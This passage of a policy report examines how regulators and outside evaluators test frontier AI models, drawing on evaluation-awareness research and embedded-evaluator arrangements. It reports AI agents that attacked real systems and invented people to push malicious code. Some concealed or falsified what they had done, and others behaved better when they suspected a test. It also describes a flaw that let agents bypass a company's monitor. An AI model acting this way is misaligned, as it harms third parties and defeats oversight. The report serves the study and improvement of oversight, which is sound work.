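Anthropic had already announced that it considered Mythos Preview too powerful for general release. AISI's test confirmed the danger and gave outsiders an independent measure of it. The published scores do not show whether AISI's work influenced Anthropic's decision to restrict the model.

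### Weak safeguards

By December 2025, UK AISI had studied more than 30 advanced systems. It could get past the safeguards of every system it tested, but the UK government reported that finding a general way round them took several hours for a newer generation of models instead of minutes, about 40 times as long. Developers already knew that safeguards can fail, but they may well not have known about a particular weakness. The UK government says that companies use AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards. The 40-fold increase cannot show how much of the improvement came from AISI's warnings and how much from the companies' own work.

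In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI said it had fixed them within one business day. The public knows about the flaws because OpenAI chose to describe them.

Government testers can also follow a trend across many models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI had predicted this kind of decline in May 2026, and its later tests confirmed the concern and showed that it was more urgent.

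### The test that reached real people

AISI's most serious published finding came from a July 2026 test meant to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times using seven models. It had switched off the cyber classifiers and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools.

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the team found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also tried to persuade real people, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. One agent left messages on GitHub, a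 site where programmers share code, and later agents found them and reused its accounts.

AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert. It eventually counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. Mythos 5 acted outside its task in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, though one agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

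AISI's set-up contributed to the agents' misbehaviour. Faulty instructions in some runs made the challenge seem impossible to solve within its intended limits, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

AISI made this finding through a general security alarm, not a test for deception, after giving capable agents a hard task and a great deal of freedom. An open-ended examination like this can expose a failure that nobody was looking for. It can also be dangerous, as it was here, where the agents acted against real people for up to three days before anyone noticed.

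AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most testing around the start of October. By then it had tightened its controls on internet access and begun monitoring tests as they ran.

### Replaying the attack

Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation to find out whether the model would have stopped if it had known that they were not.

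During a long task, a model periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Yet when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 additions. The researchers then added a section with instructions not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

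Six of the seven models in this experiment, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they acknowledged the harm when asked. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch between what the models said and did in three models, all from Anthropic.

A developer would struggle to make this comparison alone because it needs unusually deep access to a competitor's models. But AISI could not determine why the models behaved this way. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that safety training carries over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, and note that checking this would require detailed information about the training.

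In its September 2026 assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic reported that it had searched its training data and found no single cause for Mythos 5's tendency to explain away evidence. It also found that more alignment training (training meant to make a model act as its developer intends) reduced this tendency. Newer Claude models attacked less often in both organisations' experiments. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the newer models were more aware of being tested.

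### Incidents that the companies found

Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, in which Anthropic had found three break-ins by 24 July. By the end of the month, it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

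A fourth incident, from January, came to light in August. While collecting transcripts for an outside review by METR, Anthropic realised that its first search had missed a set of them. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

In all four cases, Anthropic had told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The security firm Irregular had built all these tests. eWeek reports that a misconfiguration during testing by Irregular also let a Meta model reach the internet. Google confirmed a similar case, which The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

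| Model | What it did | How the incident came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic's review, in August |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, in four runs | Anthropic's review, in July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Anthropic's review, in July |
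| Anthropic's internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped on realising that it was real | Anthropic's review, in July |
| A Meta model | Exploited a flaw in an outside service | Meta disclosed it on 6 August |
| Google's Gemini | Entered three companies' systems | Google confirmed it |
| Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Took 19 unsanctioned actions, including the attack on an open-source project | AISI's security monitoring, in July |

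Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which it said had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards believing the systems were simulated, and that Mythos 5 had also been reckless. It acknowledged that its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and added tests for it. AISI had reported its own incident in the meantime, but Anthropic attributes its change of view to a fuller analysis of its transcripts.

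### Did the testers find anything the developers had missed?

The attack on the open-source project is the best evidence that government testing can find serious problems that a developer has missed. Anthropic saw no concealment and no cooperation between agents in its own four incidents, but AISI saw an agent disguise what it had done and other agents reuse the accounts it left behind. AISI called the behaviour new and more severe than it had expected.

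But Anthropic knew by 24 July that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems during a test, and the agents in AISI's test only started acting against real people the next day. Anthropic maintains that its incidents were not "categorically new". Earlier Claude models had rationalised price-fixing in a business simulation and searched recklessly for users' credentials. On this view, testers mostly find known kinds of problem in a new model, sometimes in a worse form.

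The disagreement depends partly on how broadly a kind of failure is defined. "Recklessness" covers both a model that hunts for passwords and one that invents people to push malicious code, so almost any harmful act in pursuit of a task would count as familiar. Regulators need narrower categories, because knowing about the price-fixing would not have shown them that the maintainers of open-source software needed protection.

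In the published cases, government testers have more often confirmed known dangers than found new ones. Their tests of hacking ability, safeguards and monitoring mostly measured dangers that developers or AISI had already described. The main exceptions are the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI repaired, and the deception in AISI's test, which led AISI to rebuild its testing procedures.

These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often government testers find something new, because the testers and companies decide which ones to publish. AISI has released a detailed account of its incident, but readers cannot tell from a count of 40 American assessments what CAISI found or what the companies already knew. To settle the question, each developer could give the testers a dated list of the failures it knew about before a test began. The testers could then publish how many of their findings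 were missing from the list, without describing any weakness the company had not yet fixed.

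## Can a company or a model mislead the auditor?

An audit is useful only if the system behaves for the auditor as it does for everyone else. Some companies have deliberately made their systems behave differently for auditors, and some language models now seem to behave differently when tested without anyone planning it.

### Volkswagen's test mode

From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised official emissions tests. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs.

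The regulators' laboratory tests missed this for years. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, paid a team at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars fitted with portable measuring equipment. The council expected the cars to be clean and hoped to present them as an example to Europe. But one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory.

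The California Air Resources Board and the federal Environmental Protection Agency then questioned Volkswagen for more than a year. The company blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but California tested the updated cars and found that they still polluted too much. After the regulators refused to approve its new models, Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had installed software to cheat on emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

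The university team found the failure by measuring the cars in ordinary use, though it had not suspected fraud. Moritz Contag and colleagues later located the test-recognition code in the engine software, but they already knew what to look for.

### How an audit of a model can go wrong

A company can show the auditor a different system from the one its customers use. In 2017 the *New York Times* revealed that Uber had used a program called Greyball to show suspected city officials a fake version of its app, with cars that did not exist. An AI company could similarly connect an auditor to a better-behaved model.

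A company can also clean up only what the auditor is likely to see. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. According to the report, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, repeatedly ran the same searches itself, and deleted what it found. The regulators saw fewer scams, and Meta avoided the cost of checking its advertisers systematically.

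A company can also mislead an auditor when it explains its model. Companies often explain a complicated model with a short list of rules that reproduces most of its decisions. Many different lists may do this about equally well, so a company can choose one that looks fair even if the model isn't. Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues named this "fairwashing" in 2019. An auditor who has the model's real decisions can check for it by comparing how often the rules agree with them for each demographic group. In 2022, Ali Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues found that this agreement differed much more between groups when the explanation was fairwashed than when it was honest.

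If the company supplies the decisions, it can also choose which ones to include. Kazuto Fukuchi and colleagues showed in 2020 that a company could publish a sample that looks fair and random when it is neither. Data can also be incomplete by accident. In 2021 Facebook apologised to researchers for giving them data that left out about half of its American users.

### Comparing the auditor's answers with the users'

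An auditor can come closest to the West Virginia road test by using the product as a customer and comparing its answers with those the company provided for the audit. Godinot and colleagues work out how likely this comparison is to detect cheating.

Suppose a hiring tool must select men and women at rates no more than five percentage points apart, and the true difference is six points. The auditor tests it on 200 men and 200 women. The company can pass by changing two of the 400 answers, because two answers are 1% of either group.

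The auditor already knows the tool's true answers for some of the 400 applicants, having posed as a customer or paid real customers to share their results. If the company changes *m* of *n* answers and the auditor knows *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one change is 1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)ᵏ, where *q* is the chance that the company fails to recognise a case the auditor knows. The company would leave any case it recognised unchanged. If *q* is 0.8 and the company changes two of the 400 answers, an auditor who knows 50 of the 400 has only an 18% chance of catching it.

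Larger deceptions are easier to catch, but collecting true answers takes time and money, and is much harder for some products than others. Anyone can open a chatbot account, but an inspector can't easily pose as a patient with sepsis. An innocent company's answers may also differ from those the auditor collected, because the company has updated the model or the model gives varied answers to the same question. The auditor would then have to compare many answers statistically instead of treating one mismatch as proof of deception.

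### Hiding the auditor's questions

Godinot and colleagues propose making the company answer many more questions than the auditor will use, without telling it which ones count. Their "oblivious audit" works as follows:

1. The company and the auditor agree on a large set of candidate cases.
2. The company runs its model on all of them and commits to the answers by sending the auditor a short code. The code reveals nothing about the answers, but it lets the auditor detect any later change to them.
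3. The auditor picks a random sample of the cases and retrieves those answers using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that hides from the company which entries the auditor is reading.
4. The auditor calculates the fairness gap and checks any answers it already knows.

The auditor sees no more answers than in an ordinary audit, which should reassure a company worried about its trade secrets. The retrieval is also fast. Reading one entry took about a millisecond from a 128-kilobyte file, which could in principle hold about a million yes-or-no answers, and under four seconds from an eight-gigabyte file.

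Since the company doesn't know the sample, it has to falsify answers across the whole candidate set. It also needs a safety margin, because a random sample may look less fair than the whole set. The paper proves that a margin of √(2 ln(4/*δ*)/*n*) keeps the risk of failing the audit below *δ*, where *n* is the size of the smaller group in the sample.

The researchers simulated a company trying to hide half of its fairness gap, in seven comparisons using three public datasets. The table shows three of the comparisons, for an auditor who knows 50 true answers.

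| Data and groups compared | Answers falsified: ordinary audit | Answers falsified: hidden sample | Chance of detection: ordinary audit | Chance of detection: hidden sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS reoffending data, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit-card defaults, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech on Twitter, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The company falsifies about four times as many answers, but this overstates the benefit. The candidate set is twice as large as the sample, so doubling the number of false answers would leave their share unchanged, and detection depends on the share. The rest of the increase comes from the safety margin, which exceeds the permitted gap in all seven comparisons. In the COMPAS comparison by race, for example, the formula gives a margin of 0.11, while the permitted gap is 0.08. The gap can't be smaller than zero, so the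 researchers assumed in each comparison that the company would remove it entirely.

A real cheat might use a smaller margin, since the formula gives a larger one than necessary. A company that accepted roughly even odds of failing could use no margin at all, and would then be no easier to catch than in an ordinary audit. Hiding the sample therefore makes the company choose between a greater risk of failing and a greater risk of exposure, but the experiments probably overstate how much the risk of exposure grows.

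The method works badly when one group is small, as the Twitter results show. Godinot and colleagues also warn that passing the audit is weak evidence about cases unlike those in the candidate set. This seriously limits an auditor searching for unknown failures, who often wants to follow a strange answer with a question nobody had thought of.

### Proving which model gave the answer

Cryptography can also tie an answer to a particular model. The company first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a short code that would no longer match if the weights changed. It can then supply a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced the answer, which the auditor can check without seeing the weights.

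*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), by Suppakit Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, extended this to training. The company commits to both the training data and the weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. The auditor can then request a calculation on the hidden data or model, such as a search for copyrighted images, and receive the result with a proof that the company did the calculation correctly.

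This stops a company from switching models during the audit, but it doesn't show that customers get the same model. To show that, the company would also have to attach proofs to its answers to customers, and someone would have to check those proofs against the same commitment. Olive Franzese and colleagues (2025) later moved in this direction by designing certificates that verify fairness on the data a model receives in actual use.

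The main drawback of cryptographic proofs is the computing they require. In 2024, zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a language model with 13 billion parameters, which is far too slow for every chatbot reply. Specialised chips that certify which program they are running are faster, but the auditor then has to trust their manufacturer.

A proof also can't show that the data was accurate. The hospital could prove that it trained its sepsis alert on a certain file, but the labels in that file would still come from billing codes.

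### Arriving without notice

An unannounced inspection leaves the company little time to prepare a special version for the audit. The inspector can record a hash (a short code computed from the model's files) of the model running on the company's live servers and compare it with the hash of the model the auditor received. The inspector can also check recent logs to see whether the live system has been giving different answers from the audited model.

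This assumes that the inspector reaches the evidence first. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that Uber staff had used a system called Ripley to lock office computers remotely during police and tax raids. In one raid, in Montreal in 2015, tax investigators with a warrant left without the evidence they wanted. A company can also replace a model far faster than a carmaker can change the cars on the road, so inspectors may need to order the company to preserve evidence as soon as they arrive.

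In the EU, national authorities can inspect a company without warning, but the AI Office has to request access to a general-purpose model, which alerts the company. The office could still question the model through ordinary accounts before sending the request, then compare those answers with the ones it gets after access is granted.

Surprise visits need skilled staff and interrupt the company's work. A hospital can't stop its sepsis alert while an inspector copies it. Visiting a few companies at random would cost less than visiting them all, and any company thinking of cheating would still have to worry about being inspected.

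### When the model suspects a test

Even when an honest company hands over the right model with complete records, the model may mislead the auditor by behaving differently under test. This can happen when the model recognises that it is being tested, a tendency called evaluation awareness. The tendency can arise without anyone programming it, because test scenarios are often tidier or more dramatic than real work, and a model trained on an enormous amount of text can detect the difference.

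Models that mislead the auditor themselves are mainly a problem with language models. A sepsis alert receives a patient's measurements and can't detect an audit from them, though its owner could still deceive the auditor.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. It did so most often in the scenarios that matter most for safety, such as those about resisting shutdown.

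A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the rounds of one government test, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The figure doesn't show how often the model was convinced it was being evaluated, or how often it acted on the possibility.

Anthropic has tried to measure whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects what it does. An AI investigator reads the model's internal activity, and a judge model scores whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. This happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic barely estimates how the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction. A regulator needs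 that information to correct a test result.

A more direct method is to run the same task with and without a clue that it is a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

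Fable 5.2 also cheated far less than other models on most of a larger set of such traps, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws. An auditor who used only the traps might have concluded that the model had become honest. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line might have reminded the model of the rules as well as revealing the test.

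### What a clean result still shows

*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a model's behaviour as a function of the task and of whether the model is in a test or in real use. The auditor sees only the behaviour in tests. If the model can tell tests from real use, no number of clean results can show whether it always behaves well or does so only during tests.

By the rule of three, 1,000 tests without a failure normally rule out a failure rate above 0.3%. But suppose the model suspected a test in 960 of the 1,000 and, as a worst case, that it always behaves well when it suspects one. Then only the other 40 tests show how it acts when it suspects nothing, and they can rule out only a failure rate above about 7%. The model may also have suspected a test in some of those 40 without writing it down.

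A clean result is still useful because it shows that the model can identify the right behaviour and carry it out. If the model later misbehaves in a similar case, an auditor can rule out ignorance as the cause. Suspecting a test also doesn't give a model information it lacks. If a chatbot gives correct doses for dialysis patients throughout a test, it has that information, though it may use it less carefully outside the test. Many of the failures that outside researchers have found, such as the bias in the American health-needs score, were ones that a model couldn't have hidden by behaving well.

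Bad behaviour in a test is stronger evidence than good behaviour. A company may argue that its model misbehaved only because it thought the situation was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend still treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure. Mythos 5, for example, gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated.

A clean result is also easier to interpret when the auditor reports how often the model could recognise the test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models work as research assistants inside a simulated AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. They confirmed none, but found that models could distinguish the tests from real use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that its models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

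### What white-box checks add

An auditor who can read a model's internal activity may detect suspicion of being tested that the model doesn't write down. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that trains one copy of a model to describe this activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. The reconstruction works only if the description preserves enough information about the activity. According to the website Live in the Future, the method found unspoken awareness of being evaluated on 26% of coding benchmark problems, but in less than 1% of real conversations.

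That contrast makes the method more credible, since a detector that raised false alarms everywhere would have raised them in real conversations too. But nobody can check the translation against what the model actually suspected. The text could also reflect features that benchmark problems share, such as their tidy format, rather than a belief that affects the answer.

An auditor can also suppress the model's internal activity associated with tests and run the test again. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that when Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5, its rate of misaligned responses sometimes rose. According to the online summary *Evaluation Awareness*, suppression made Mythos Preview more willing to help with misuse but had little effect on deception.

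These results suggest that ordinary tests made the models look somewhat safer than they were. They don't show how much safer, because changing a model's internal activity can have side effects, such as impairing its judgement about what is harmful. It can also produce false confessions, as it did with some of the 56 planted models. An auditor can check for these side effects by suppressing unrelated activity to the same extent and seeing whether the model misbehaves just as often.

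Companies could also train models to ignore signs of a test. Santos-Grueiro tried this on open models with three planted failures, including one in which a trigger made the model write insecure code. The training reduced the failures without measurably reducing the models' usefulness. But in some cases the model's internal activity still revealed whether it was in a test, and sometimes stronger training made the failure disappear and then return. The method makes it harder for a model to behave differently under test but can't rule it out.

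Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for their developers, argues that outside evaluators need white-box access to deal with models' awareness of being tested, whether or not the models express it. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* notes that Apollo had given this awareness as one reason it could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6. Jordan Taylor, an AISI researcher giving a personal view, thinks auditors can usually find hidden goals planted in today's models by using white-box techniques or by writing the start of the model's reply. Taylor thinks this may get harder as models improve.

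The auditor's other option is to study real use, as the West Virginia team did. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that oversight should depend less on tests before release and more on staged release, live monitoring and incident handling. An auditor could compare how often a model cheats in tests with how often it cheats in a sample of customers' logs. A large difference would be a warning even if nobody knew the cause. But the logs contain private conversations, and an agent may falsify its own records, as some did during the attack on Hugging Face. Any failure the auditor finds in the logs has also already reached real people.

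## Who should carry out the inspection, and on what terms?

To find a failure before it reaches the public, an inspector has to look inside the company while it is still training and testing the system. A regulator can send its own staff, appoint outside experts or license private firms to inspect. Since September 2026, several AI companies have also promised to host embedded evaluators, who work inside the company.

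### The regulator's own staff

A regulator's inspectors don't depend on the company for their pay, and they can use legal powers to follow a lead from one document to the next. They also see several companies, which helped NHTSA recognise Tesla as an outlier. But regulators are usually short of specialists, because AI companies hire the same people and pay them far more.

The EU's AI Office had a little over 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists. It also has to promote AI in Europe and coordinate national authorities. The UK's AISI had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, but it can't compel anyone to cooperate. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). In 2024 the US Congress allowed up to $10 million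 for the institute that became CAISI. An opinion article, Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work*, argues that the US government lacks much of the expertise it needs to regulate AI.

Regulators in some other industries keep staff on site. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the research institute GovAI, gives two American examples. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has a continuous presence at those with assets over $500 billion.

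### Appointed experts

A regulator can appoint outside experts whom it can't afford to keep on staff. In 2025 the European Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside technical help with AI safety. An expert appointed by the Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model relies on the Commission's legal right of access, so the expert doesn't need the company's goodwill.

An expert contracted to test for one risk has less freedom than a permanent inspector to pursue other problems. Suppose someone hired to measure a model's hacking ability notices that it gives dialysis patients the wrong doses. The expert can tell the regulator, but investigating further may require a new contract and access request. A regulator could reduce this difficulty by paying for some unassigned time in every contract.

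### Licensed private verifiers

When private firms do the inspecting, the companies they inspect usually pay, and the number of inspectors can grow with demand. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would license such firms. Illinois has already passed SB 315, which requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries from January 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). These audits check whether a developer complies with SB 315 itself, so an auditor who notices another problem may have neither the duty nor the time to investigate it.

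European medical-device law has long depended on private verifiers, and one of them missed a serious fraud. Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. The German firm TÜV Rheinland, which certified the company's quality system, visited its premises eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance and never inspected the business records, which might have shown what silicone the company bought. French regulators found the industrial silicone when they inspected the factory in 2010. EU law now requires such verifiers to make unannounced visits to device makers at least once every five years.

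The European Commission's AI Office is developing a system to score outside evaluators of general-purpose models on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal at a workshop with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. In its report on the workshop, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the office states that evaluators should be free from a provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. A strict reading of this requirement would count against any firm that the provider pays.

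### Evaluators inside the company

Charnock and colleagues describe the first embedded evaluation of an AI developer's internal systems, which took place in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents.

The monitoring covered only activity that Anthropic's software labelled as coming from Claude Code, its programming tool. METR found that changing a single setting gave an agent's activity a different label, which let it bypass the monitor. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. It also found a bug that left some agents' helpers unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed in less than 24 hours.

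This is good evidence that embedded evaluators can find failures that the owner doesn't know about. The flaws were in the controls around the model, so questioning the model would not have revealed them. But the evidence comes from one evaluator at one company that volunteered, and METR knew which system to attack.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the Hugging Face intrusion to make a similar case. Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

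The table compares the four arrangements as they usually work.

| | Independence | Skill | Cost | Depth of access | Unexpected leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's own staff | High, though long postings can weaken it | Often too few specialists | Public money, every year | Whatever the law allows | Good, within the regulator's legal powers |
| Appointed experts | Fairly high, if the regulator checks for conflicts | High in their own subject | Public money, for each contract | The regulator's | Limited by the contract |
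| Licensed verifiers | Weak if the company chooses and pays them | Varies | Mostly the company's | Whatever the law or licence specifies | Poor if they only check compliance |
| Embedded evaluators | Depends on the agreement | High, but few are available | The company's or donors' money, plus staff time | Potentially the deepest | Good within the agreed scope |

A regulator can combine these arrangements. The Commission could appoint experienced evaluators and use its own powers to place them inside a company without needing the company's consent. Hungary has proposed placing EU teams inside AI laboratories. Such teams could have both the depth of embedded evaluation and the independence of a regulator, if the EU could find enough qualified people.

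### What the companies promised

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. He promised them ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September, and the heads of xAI and Microsoft expressed general support.

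On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent and control their own reports. AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings.
2. Each company should host several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree.
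3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and be able to speak directly to the company's board.
4. The company should not retaliate over unflattering findings, and the evaluators' funding should be safe if they report any.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

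Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute a developer's safety claims. It also warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings don't affect the developer's decisions.

Starting from a company's claim gives evaluators a clear task and makes it harder for the company to dismiss the result as irrelevant. This approach is less suited to finding failures that nobody has described, because companies make claims about dangers they have already thought of. Evaluators can partly overcome this by choosing broad claims, such as a claim that the company's monitoring covers all of its agents.

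### What OpenAI agreed to

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control. They will look at training, tests and internal use, and at whether the models' reasoning would give such attempts away.
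- Transluce, a research organisation, is sending staff for six weeks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) so far.
- Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, will analyse models' internal activity, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

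METR's task is the closest to an open-ended search. It covers failures that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have missed, and METR can set its own priorities. But METR is limited to one training run and the agreed access. Apollo's work concerns one broad kind of failure, so a model that gave patients the wrong doses could still pass.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as apparently much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. The assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", and they agree with OpenAI on what each evaluation needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but says the company appears to be retreating from Altman's promise.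 He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

OpenAI could fairly reply that employees don't see everything either, since a safety researcher at a large company may have no access to another team's code. But for finding unknown failures, initial access matters less than being able to follow a clue outside the agreed scope. An employee who finds one can usually ask a colleague or a manager, while an outside assessor may have to renegotiate the scope.

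### The terms still to settle

Charnock and colleagues list seven questions that a developer and its evaluators have to answer. The table gives Charnock and colleagues' recommendations, which mainly concern risks from AI that developers use internally.

| Question | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of AI agents, the limits on what agents can do, and whether models behave as intended |
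| How do they gather evidence? | From systems, staff and documents, with access equal to that of employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | Continuously |
| When do they look more closely? | After serious incidents or major changes |
| What does the contract cover? | Access, security, independence and legal protection |
| What do they publish? | A detailed report at least every quarter |
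| Who hears about serious findings? | A senior employee responsible for safety, then the board or another oversight body |

How long evaluators stay at a company affects what they can find. With a fixed end date, they may ignore an unexpected clue because pursuing it would delay the work they promised to finish. Continuous access removes that pressure and lets them check whether a repair still works after the company changes its systems. But it takes more staff, and evaluators who share an office with a company's employees for years may become reluctant to criticise them. Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' colleagues who don't work at the company should periodically review the findings.

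For a regulator, the most important gap is in the last row. An embedded evaluator could report a serious failure to the board without the regulator learning of it. Charnock and colleagues want later agreements to let evaluators go to a government body when a company's own oversight fails, but they expect this to be difficult while the arrangement is voluntary. A law could instead require evaluators to report certain findings directly to the regulator.

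The AI Office plans an online workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks who might grade evaluators, how they could widen an assessment once it has begun, and on what grounds a provider might redact or delay a report. The answers could shape how the office uses embedded evaluators, but the workshop will not create a duty to host them.

### Who pays?

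Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator and is paying for the work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or an average of at least $200 million a year each. That is roughly twice AISI's annual budget in 2025. Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, so the choice appears to break the AI Evaluator Forum's condition about other business. Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better, but said neither existed yet.

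Evaluators have a reasonable case for charging companies. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research asks for a fair market price, arguing that a healthy evaluation industry has to pay for skilled work. Apollo refuses payment that depends on the result, takes no separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from its evaluation. These rules prevent the crudest conflicts, but an evaluator may still soften its findings in the hope of another contract.

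An evaluator that refuses payment can still depend on the company it evaluates. METR took no money for its inquiry at OpenAI, but it relied on free access to OpenAI's models and needs the company's goodwill to return.

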